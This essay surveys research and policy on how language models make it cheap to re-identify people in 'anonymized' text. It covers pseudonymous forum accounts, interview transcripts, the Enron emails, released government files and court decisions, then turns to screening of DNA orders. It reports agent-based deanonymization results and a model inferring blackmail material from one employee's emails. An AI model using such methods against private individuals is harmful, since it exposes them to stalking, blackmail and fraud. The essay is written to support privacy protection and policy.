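An organization can't recall old text once other people have copied it, so it can't fix that text the way a software maker repairs old code. Hospitals, universities and companies have removed names from a great deal of text, including interviews, survey comments and case notes, and then published or shared it. Many people also write online under invented names. Both practices are meant to prevent re-identification, which is working out who a person is from data or text that doesn't include their name.

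### Why removing names used to work

Researchers have known for decades that removing names does not make data anonymous. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite the best-known results. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and linked them to public IMDb profiles, using only a handful of ratings per person. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's team found that knowing where people were at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them in mobile phone records.

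All of these studies used structured data, in which every record has the same fields. A program can easily compare the birth dates in two tables, but prose has no fields to compare. A forum user may mention a former employer in one comment, a child's age in another and a local bus route two years later. Somebody had to read all the comments, notice which details mattered and look for a person who fit them. A skilled investigator could do this, but it might take hours, so it was worth doing only for valuable targets. Everyone else was protected by practical obscurity, and investigators left most pseudonymous accounts alone.

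### Tests on Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the investigator's work. To score the test, they needed to know who each writer was, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access to identify each person.

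The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it gave no name for nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Its recall, the share of all the people that it found, was 67%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Results on two smaller groups of Reddit users were weaker, with recall of 25% to 52% at a precision of 72% to 90%.

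An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall. Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a larger test that ran in the opposite direction, starting with a known person and looking for their unknown account, as a stalker or an employer might. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method found about one person (0.1% recall). Language models found about 445 people (45.1% recall), with four or five wrong matches. At 90% precision, the models found about 90 more people but made about 55 more mistakes.

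Everyone in that test had an account to find, which makes high precision easier to reach. Suppose a company searches for the accounts of its 10,000 employees, and only 100 of them have one. If the search finds 45 of those accounts but also assigns a stranger's account to 0.5% of the other 9,900 employees, it produces about 50 false matches, and slightly more than half of its results are wrong. Using Reddit accounts that they had split in two, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a cautious attacker could find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one.

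People who write more are much easier to trace. In a test that matched Reddit users across separate communities using only their opinions on films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News profiles are easier to identify than typical ones. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding their identity, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The 67% is therefore probably too high for the average pseudonymous account. They argue that the precision should carry over better, because a well-calibrated attacker gives no answer when the evidence is weak. This is reasonable, but they could not confirm it because, for ethical reasons, they did not try their method on Hacker News or Reddit users who were hiding their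 identity.

### Scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Some evidence concerns people who had not made their identities public. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The company had redacted some details, but Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, soon matched 6 of 24 scientists' transcripts to specific publications. Each took about four minutes and cost under $0.50.

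Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct. The other two did not fit everything in the transcript. The researchers could not fully verify the nine because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

Being identified could hurt these scientists. Li noted that some had criticized colleagues, admitted doubting their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

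Li's group at Northeastern University later searched all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) reported 53 transcripts that the researchers could trace to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reported 43 matches (3.4%) after several rounds of checking. The two figures differ partly because "identified" has no agreed threshold. For most participants, the agents found no match that the researchers could verify. But the risk may grow, since a scientist who described unpublished work becomes easier to find once the paper comes out.

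### Cheap reading

Lermen and colleagues mainly argue that language models have lowered the cost of re-identification more than they have expanded what is possible. The models used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. If such an investigator charged $50 an hour and needed four hours per person, investigating the 338 Hacker News users would cost $67,600, compared with at most about $1,350 for the agent. Hardly anyone would pay the investigator's price to search for people they had no particular interest in, but one person with a grudge could afford to have the agent try every regular member of a small forum.

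The claim is convincing, although the hours are an estimate because the team did not hire investigators for comparison. But it omits what the models learned in training. Wen and Li found that three models could identify 15% to 28% of the people in their test from training alone, without any web search, and no investigator remembers that many strangers. Lermen and colleagues had suspected that memory might play some part in their results too, but they thought reasoning mattered more, since the models did better when given more time to reason.

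Wen and Li built their test so that the correct identities would be known. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit forum. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Since everyone in the test had a public profile, this figure, like the one for Hacker News, is weak evidence about the general population.

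Two of those five set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An AI company can program its own service to refuse re-identification requests, but it can't control a model on someone else's computer. Refusals are hard to design even for a company's own service, because re-identification consists largely of summarizing and searching, which millions of people do for ordinary reasons.

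Some texts are harder to trace to people than others. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles.

### How well different kinds of editing protect people

Organizations commonly anonymize text with software that masks names, places and similar details. Wen and Li compared this masking with other treatments on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one model had identified before treatment. The last column averages results over 12 model set-ups, some much weaker than others.

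| Treatment | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages that a trained model marked as risky removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced by false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking software looks for names, but people often reveal who they are through ordinary phrases, such as a job title combined with a project and a date. False details protected people better than masking, but they also mislead the honest researchers for whom the text was published.

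Wen and Li also instructed the models to protect privacy, which reduced the average to 21.6%. AI companies would have to add this instruction, since an attacker would not. It was also less effective than it appears from that average, because in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already come across the name in its search.

Language models can also rewrite text to protect the speaker. Li and colleagues tested this on their 53 traceable Anthropic transcripts, using three models as attackers. Ordinary masking left 26 to 40 identifiable, depending on the attacker, and an earlier AI rewriting tool left 10 to 12. The team's own tool left zero to seven and kept roughly three quarters of the information a researcher might want. These are the best results on real interviews, but stronger models have come out since, and the team has an interest in its own tool doing well.

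Editing one post at a time may not do much to protect people with pseudonymous accounts, because details that are harmless on their own can identify the author when combined. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a method that considers everything an author has released as a whole.

### When anonymous data becomes personal again

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the difference depends on whether anyone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available. A set of interviews may therefore count as anonymous when tracing the speakers would take weeks of skilled work, but the same transcripts may count as personal data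 once an AI agent can do it for $4 each.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the chance of identifying someone from anonymised data need not be zero but must be insignificant in practice. If it rises above that level, the data "should again be considered personal", and the organization that controls them becomes accountable for what it does with them. The EDPB expects AI, especially agents, to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification. It also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

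The draft guidelines update a 2014 opinion. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

The draft treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it, which is a demanding rule for anyone who holds many interviews. By this standard, 43 traceable people among 1,250 would make the whole collection personal data, unless the holder separated those 43 people's records from the rest. However, a method of identification does not count if it yields one right answer among many wrong ones and its user cannot tell which is right.

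Agents are increasingly able to separate their correct guesses about a person's identity from their wrong ones. For six set-ups in Wen and Li's test, only 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were right, but 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were right. An attacker could ignore the rest, which makes it harder for an organization to argue that such guesses are too unreliable to matter.

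The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) added that whether pseudonymised data is personal can depend on who holds it. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

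The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release of September 4, 2025, summarizes three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not analyse each comment to establish the link. Coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, so it applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

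The SRB ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses identical definitions, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. Under the ruling, coded text may be anonymous in the recipient's hands, which seems to help organizations that share it. For free text, however, keeping the key secret may no longer be enough, because a recipient with an AI agent might identify the author of a detailed comment from its content alone. The EDPB adds that the recipient's own inability to identify people is not decisive if it is likely to pass the data to someone who could. With published text, this could be anyone, including an investigative journalist.

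EU governments plan to keep this test. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on a package of changes to digital law on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymization. A September draft would have stated that coded data are not personal data for an organization that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Even if such wording becomes law, an organization relying on it will need to know whom it can identify with current AI tools.

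### What holders of "anonymized" text can do

An organization that has not yet published its text has the most options. It can keep the text on its own systems and give approved researchers access, which it can withdraw if the risk grows. The EDPB accepts that proper access controls reduce the number of people whose ability to re-identify someone must be considered. A contract that forbids re-identification is worth having, but the EDPB treats it only as a supplement to technical measures because the parties can change or ignore it.

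Before any release, the organization can have a specialist use current AI tools to try to identify people in the text. Lermen and colleagues recommend this test because publication is irreversible. It should cover the whole collection if possible. With 43 traceable interviews among 1,250, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about half the time. The specialist will handle personal data during the test, so the organization needs a legal basis for it, and the results need as much protection as the original names.

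If the test identifies people, masking more names will probably not solve the problem. Rewriting the risky passages protects people better but makes the text less useful, so someone who knows the research should judge whether the result is still worth publishing. For some research questions, a table of totals would work as well as the full interviews.

Text that an organization released years ago is harder to deal with. Taking it down prevents new downloads but does not affect existing copies, though it may still be worthwhile if few people have downloaded the text. The EDPB does not expect organizations that properly applied its 2014 opinion to repeat the whole assessment when the new guidelines appear, but it recommends checking the risk periodically. Since the best tools improved considerably between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, checking every five years would not be often enough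 for detailed interviews. The EDPB also wants organizations to record how they anonymized data and tested the result, which would make later checks easier.

Future interviews can collect fewer identifying details. Li found that participants often revealed them only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. An interview about how a chemist uses AI may not need to cover which compound she worked on.

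Organizations should also be careful about what they promise. Anthropic's interviewer told participants from the general workforce that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have understood as a promise of anonymity. When Li reported the transcript matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In its draft, the EDPB tells organizations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified.

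## Archives that hold secrets nobody had time to read

Most organizations have never edited sensitive details out of their old mailboxes, shared drives or scanned paper files, because they didn't expect anyone to read them. These archives can contain passwords, medical details and private quarrels, usually under people's real names. Their size kept much of this material obscure, even after someone had stolen it. A thief who copied half a million emails ten years ago could search them for obvious words, but reading them all, at one a minute, would have taken about four years of full-time work.

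### The Enron emails

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this protection language models had removed. They used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. In the first test, they searched the emails for passwords with a language model and with a standard tool that companies use to find confidential data.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
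| Passwords found | Slightly more than 300 | More than 600 |
| Precision | Just under 70% | Above 95% |
| Cost of searching the whole collection | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The model found twice as many passwords as the standard tool, with far fewer false alarms, but it cost at least 40 times as much. By the team's calculation, a thief would profit from using the model if a password was worth more than 40 cents. When the team translated a sample of the documents, the standard tool's count fell from about 330 passwords in English to 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the model's count varied by no more than 6%.

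Keyword searches rarely find a secret that nobody states outright. For the second test, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. With no further help, the model pieced together clues scattered across many messages and correctly concluded that one employee was hiding something in their private life that a blackmailer could have used.

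No other model in the test could do this reliably, and running this one on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, the search would cost only $20 for each of the 150 employees, but the team reported just one such discovery among them. The emails are also more than 20 years old, and people now send passwords by email far less often, so the counts are a poor guide to a modern mailbox. The comparison between the two tools is more informative.

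Prices were already falling quickly. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models available for the password search, was more accurate at that task than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4 did at launch. Another hundredfold drop would cut the cost of searching for personal secrets from $20 to 20 cents per employee.

Both commercial and freely downloadable models have also become more capable. Wen and Li found with interviews that some downloadable models are now as good as the best commercial ones at tracing a text to the person behind it. A thief therefore doesn't need to use a service that might report the search.

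In a November 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), Nicholas Carlini argued that almost everyone has done something they could be blackmailed over, and that malicious software could read every file on a victim's computer to find it. If he is right, data stolen years ago is also at risk, because a thief who kept a copy can search it again whenever a better model comes out. Some of that data will have lost its value, since people change passwords and close accounts, but embarrassing facts stay useful to a blackmailer for longer.

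### The Kennedy assassination files

On March 18, 2025, the US government released more than 80,000 pages of records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, which the National Archives (2025) published in under 24 hours. According to EPIC (2025), an American privacy organization, the pages exposed Social Security numbers and other personal details of over 400 officials, including former congressional staff. Many of those people are still alive, and a thief can use a Social Security number to borrow money in its owner's name.

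The government had known that the records contained sensitive details. In written testimony to Congress, EPIC's director of litigation, Davisson (2025), noted that the National Archives had already published many of them with those details blacked out. The new release removed the redactions. Davisson said officials had apparently ignored the normal screening procedures in their hurry.

Journalists noticed within two days. Haslett and Brennan (2025), in *Released JFK files reveal Social Security numbers of former staffers*, confirmed that the release had exposed two people who once investigated the assassination for Congress. The government responded by screening the files for exposed numbers and offering the people affected credit monitoring and new Social Security numbers, according to an Associated Press story in The Journal (2025).

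AI had some part in preparing the release, but nobody has shown that it caused the exposure. In ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, said AI tools had sped up the release of tens of thousands of documents on the assassinations of Kennedy and his brother Robert, compared with having people look at every page. She said people had used the tools to look for things that might be sensitive for living relatives, but did not say whether they had also used them to look for Social Security numbers.

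A language model could have found most of those numbers before publication. Carlini and colleagues ran one on 83,741 of the released pages, many of them poor scans or handwritten. It flagged 767 possible Social Security numbers, of which 708 were correct. Ordinary text-recognition software combined with the standard search tool found only 142. This comparison favours the model because the list of correct numbers came from its own results. The model also refused to transcribe 1,067 pages. Still, an agency relying on the standard tool would have missed about four in five of the numbers the model found.

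Reading 83,741 pages at one a minute takes about 1,400 hours, or a week's work for 35 people. The government could have spared that much staff time for records it had kept for decades. After publication, anyone with a similar model could collect the numbers without reading the pages themselves, so an identifier in faint handwriting was no longer much safer than one in clear type.

### The Epstein files

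The Epstein Files Transparency Act gave the US Justice Department until December 19, 2025 to publish its unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused minors. The law sharply limited the reasons for withholding records but required the department to protect victims' identities. Two days after the deadline, Fortune (2025) reported that the department was releasing the records in stages because it needed time to review them. A sponsor of the law said less than 1% of the files had been released.

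The largest release came on January 30, 2026. KTVU's *Epstein files latest* (2026) reports that it contained 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. At a minute a page, one person working full-time would need about 29 years to read the pages alone.

The redaction failed in many places, exposing victims' names, email addresses and intimate photographs. Lawyers told a New York judge that this had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". PBS (2026) reported that the department withdrew several thousand documents and other items. Victims and their lawyers had found some of these, and the department had found others through its own checks. According to Michigan Public (2026), victims also kept reporting nicknames, family names and addresses that the department had not known to look for, and its staff then searched for those. A list of names could therefore not have been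 enough, because often only the victims knew which details would identify them.

Six months later, DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by Germany's international broadcaster, still found dozens of files on the official site that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, the department had blacked out a survivor's name on every page except the last. It had also published two versions of a recorded call to a tip line, one with the caller's full name and contact details audible. More than 500,000 files had disappeared from the site within about two weeks of the release, though DW did not establish that every removal was for privacy reasons.

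The department's inspector general began an audit in April, and in July several lawmakers proposed a second act that would let survivors sue. Survivors have reported harassment and physical threats.

A department lawyer told the court that the causes included "human or technical error" and did not mention AI. There is no good evidence that AI caused the exposure or that anyone used it to find victims. The errors are dangerous even without AI, because journalists and hostile readers were searching these files closely. But a name on the last page of one transcript among 3.5 million pages once had a fair chance of going unnoticed, and that chance is smaller when a model can read them all.

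### Anonymized court decisions

Many European courts have long removed names from their decisions before publishing them, and researchers have tested how well this works. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, asked 54 law students to recover what courts had hidden in 50 decisions, using only the internet. An attempt took about 33 minutes and cost €7 in vouchers. The students verifiably recovered 120 of 484 hidden details (25%). Cities and public authorities were easier to identify than individuals. For 15 of the 120, the court had left the answer elsewhere in the same decision.

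Language models initially did much worse. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether several models could identify people in 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's highest court. The court checked the plausible guesses, and the models had identified one person. When the team tried GPT-4 on 50 of the rulings, the model kept answering that the name was not in the text, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy.

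The team then took seven rulings that it had linked to people through press reports. When GPT-4 could also search a collection of news articles that included those reports, it identified five of the seven people. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary rulings, because the team had chosen cases in which identification was possible. But the result suggests that the models had mainly lacked the right articles. The researchers gathered about 100 articles per ruling by hand, and an agent with web access can now do much of that searching itself. In Wen and Li's test on interviews, agents named the right person more than 88% of the time when that person had appeared in the search results.

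Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured the effect of background material more directly, on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A small language model recovered about 7% of direct identifiers, such as names, when it had general material such as case summaries, and about 81% when it also had the original judgments. The second figure is a worst case, but it can easily arise when a public body publishes a document, withdraws it and puts up a redacted version, because somebody probably still has the first version.

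None of these tests used a 2026 agent on court decisions, so they probably understate the risk for people whose cases were in the news. People in everyday disputes appear to be safer. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert 2025) describes an experiment in which six people tried to identify those involved in ten German district court judgments, chosen for their many revealing details. They correctly identified an insurance company and a city but no private individual, and they made many false matches. In a separate set of 17 more prominent cases, the few successes came mostly from press coverage. Ten judgments is a small sample, and the testers were human, but an agent would also struggle to identify a tenant whose quarrel with a landlord nobody had written about.

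### Redaction by software

German courts decide about 1.5 million cases a year. They publish 1.3% of the decisions, according to Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association. Redacting the rest by hand would take an enormous amount of work, so Stephanie Evert's team at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg trained language models to do it. The software found 98.9% of direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, in district court tenancy cases and 99.1% in traffic cases.

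Even software that catches 99% of names and addresses leaves many errors at this scale. Suppose each judgment contains ten names or addresses, and the software has a 1% chance of missing each one. Almost one judgment in ten would then contain at least one missed name or address, or about 140,000 judgments a year if the courts published everything. Evert assumes that a single missed name is enough to identify someone.

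In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert said that human redactors overlook more than her software does, especially in long texts. Many ministries want a person to check the software's work, but she doubts this helps much, because people pay less attention as the software gets better. She gives the example of a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow". The software misses the name throughout the judgment, and a tired reader may miss it too.

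Evert therefore favours fully automatic redaction, but only for types of case where tests have shown that the software does better than people. She has a stake in this approach, and the ministries reasonably object that it's unclear who would be responsible for the software's errors. At Switzerland's highest court, software suggests redactions and people decide. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that an earlier project raised the share of sensitive passages this software finds from 83% to 93%, so staff still have to notice the remaining one in 14 themselves.

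The 99% figure comes from narrow types of text that the team had trained its models on. Each training document needed six annotators and adjudicators. An agency with a mixed collection of emails, photographs, handwriting and recordings should expect more errors, and should measure them on a sample before relying on the software. For agencies that also test a release by trying to re-identify people, Li and colleagues recommend using several AI models, since one may find what another misses.

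Courts could anonymize their decisions better with little effort by no longer using initials. In the experiment by Deuber and colleagues, details that courts had shortened to initials were almost four times as likely to appear among the confirmed recoveries as those they had left out completely. Some German courts have nevertheless held that initials are enough. Evert considers realistic invented names safer, and they also keep the text readable. False details are less of a problem in court decisions than in research interviews, because legal reasoning seldom depends on a witness's name.

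### Deleting records on schedule

An organization doesn't have to redact or protect what it no longer has. European data protection law requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need, and most email systems can delete old messages automatically. If a company receives about the same amount of mail each year and keeps two years of it instead of ten, an intruder gets roughly a fifth as much. But deletion only helps if it happens before files are stolen or released. When the Justice Department withdrew files from its website, it could not remove the copies that a volunteer project had already made.

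Deletion also destroys evidence. Carlini and colleagues had a model process 680 recordings of Enron's business calls and meetings, for at most $15, and it found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. With a strict deletion schedule, Enron might have erased them before any investigator asked for them. This is why organizations generally have to stop deleting relevant records when they expect a lawsuit or an investigation, and public bodies often have to keep records permanently.

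Deleting each type of record on a fixed schedule is easier to defend than deciding case by case, because managers cannot use the schedule to remove whatever embarrasses them. An organization can move records it must keep for years into separate storage that few people can open. An intruder who takes over one employee's mailbox then won't find ten years of correspondence in it, but a court can still obtain those records.

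### The case for open archives

Historians, journalists and citizens lose something whenever an archive is closed, destroyed or heavily redacted. EPIC criticized the Kennedy release but firmly supports the law that requires disclosure. AARP reported that Jefferson Morley, vice president of a foundation that collects records on the assassination, called the release "the most positive news" on the files since the 1990s. He said it had ended much of the secrecy about trivial matters, although two thirds of the promised files were still missing. AI also makes such releases more useful, because the tools that help identity thieves search 80,000 badly scanned pages also help historians.

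Published judgments show how courts interpret the law and let the press and the public check what judges are doing. Bitkom wants courts to publish judgments as freely reusable data, with the parties anonymized. Its members would probably profit from building legal software on that data, but small non-profit publishers would benefit too.

Those publishers can also be sued over a court's mistakes. A man sued Openjur, a German association that offers free access to judgments, because a court's faulty anonymization had left his name in one of them. According to heise online's *Anonymization error*, Openjur removed the name as soon as he complained, and it won the initial ruling. He can still appeal, and the association has been collecting donations for its defence. Fewer volunteers will republish court texts if doing so exposes them to lawsuits.

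The Epstein files show how closely the two interests can be connected. DW was able to discover that half a million files had disappeared only because the volunteer project had copied the early releases. Those copies also keep victims' details in circulation. One survivor complained to Congress that redactions still protected the rich and powerful while her own name was public, so the department had apparently hidden both too much and too little.

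Privacy and openness conflicted much less over the Kennedy files. No historian needs a former staffer's Social Security number, and after more than 60 years, a few weeks of screening would have done researchers little harm. The Epstein records are harder to redact, because a passage that shows who took part in the abuse may also identify a victim. The department could have let victims' lawyers check such passages before publication. That would have delayed the release further, but the victims would not have had to find the mistakes after the records were public.

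## Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order need to check each order for dangerous sequences. A laboratory sends a sequence, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. Nearly all of this DNA goes into ordinary research, including work on vaccines and medicines. But some sequences come from dangerous viruses or bacteria, or carry the instructions for a toxin, and a few customers might misuse them.

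In synthesis screening, suppliers check both the order and the customer before they ship DNA. They compare the order with lists of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the order. If either check raises a doubt, an employee usually looks into it, and the supplier may ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

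### Two decades of voluntary checks

Some American suppliers began screening DNA orders in the early 2000s, although no law required it, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* by RAND Corporation researchers Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026). In 2006, a Guardian reporter showed how patchy the checks were by buying a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which scientists had helped him choose to minimize the hazard. That December, an advisory board to the US government recommended mandatory common standards for screening and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. The government did not adopt such a funding rule until 2024.

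Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could change it quickly as the science advanced and because it did not require a new body of inspectors. The government issued the guidance in 2010 and promised to review it regularly. It began a review in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in 2023. By then, DNA synthesis had become much cheaper and more widely used.

Expert review of doubtful orders was expensive for suppliers, and as the price of DNA fell, each sale left less money to pay for it. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing the experts with an automatic comparison against a preselected, regularly updated list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan within months, after others in the field criticized it. Later that year, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC),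 whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol.

The voluntary system looked adequate to many people. A 2015 report found widespread compliance. Some experts also argued that few people had the practical skill to do harm with the DNA they might obtain, a claim that researchers have since tested in laboratories. As with other dormant weaknesses, a later obstacle, in this case the difficulty of using the DNA, made up for patchy screening of orders.

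By 2024, major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. China is the largest market without national guidance on screening, although leading Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen. When researchers placed officially authorized test orders in the United States, most suppliers filled orders they should have questioned.

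The test result may be consistent with the reports of widespread compliance, because a company can have a screening programme that works badly. Until recently, customers and regulators had no good way to tell which programmes worked. Beal and Alexanian (2025) observed in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that the field had no agreed way to verify that a supplier's screening was effective. A careful company therefore paid for checks that it could not prove were better than a careless competitor's. If the careless competitor's DNA contributed to an outbreak, nearly all the harm would fall on people who had never bought from either company.

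### A gap in the screening tools

In late 2023, Microsoft scientists were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that protein-design software, which has many medical uses, exposed a gap in the tools DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The gap had probably mattered little before such software existed, because few people could design new proteins.

The scientists confidentially alerted screening-tool developers, DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers, and worked with them for 10 months on tests and an update. The results appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025, after the update was in wide use. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the updated tools detected, on average, 97% of the test sequences that their computer analysis rated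 most likely to be hazardous.

The remaining 3% is a real shortfall, but its practical importance is hard to judge because the study was done entirely on computers and did not establish that any of the designs would work as a protein. The 97% is also an average, which can hide differences between tools. More importantly, it applies only to suppliers that screen orders and have installed the update. It also leaves out the customer check, which might stop a suspicious buyer even when the sequence check misses something.

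The tools screen for known proteins of concern. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organization that collects expert comment for journalists, thought they may eventually face the harder problem of recognizing harmful proteins that nobody has made or seen before. The 2025 update is therefore unlikely to be the last.

The repair went more smoothly than most repairs to open-source software, probably because the people who found the gap, the people who could fix it and some of the suppliers who would use the fix were all working on one project. They also had only one problem to fix, whereas software maintainers have received thousands of reports.

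### Controlled access to the sensitive data

Once the update was in use, the team still had to decide what to publish. Other scientists need data and methods to check a result and build on it, but these data and methods could also help someone cause harm. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

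The team published the paper but put the sensitive material under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the arrangement works:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their institution and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person and the purpose are legitimate.
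3. The material is in tiers according to its potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so approval need not mean access to everything.
4. The researcher signs an agreement suited to the request, including a duty of confidentiality, before receiving anything.

IBBIS can release material when the risk has passed, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. *Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes this makes it the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

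This approach is better than publishing everything or nothing, and it could suit other findings whose general conclusions are important but whose details are dangerous to publish. Unlike complete secrecy, it lets outsiders verify the work, and it assigns someone to reconsider the restrictions later. People who hold interview transcripts could use a similar approach.

Its main weakness is that everyone depends on the committee's judgement. Researchers in poorer countries or at little-known institutions may find it hard to prove that they are legitimate if the committee is too strict. If it is too lenient, it cannot recall a file that an approved user has passed on. IBBIS develops free screening software, and one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the study. This gives it the expertise to judge requests, but it would be better if some committee members had no connection with the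 project.

### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first requirements were to apply from April 26, 2025, and stricter ones from October 13, 2026.

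On May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's first compliance date, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) announced on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would do so, but the August deadline passed without a new version. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still described the way forward as uncertain.

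The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it largely favourably in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. Like the 2024 framework, it applies to buyers, requiring anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy from an approved supplier. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with a verified tool, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

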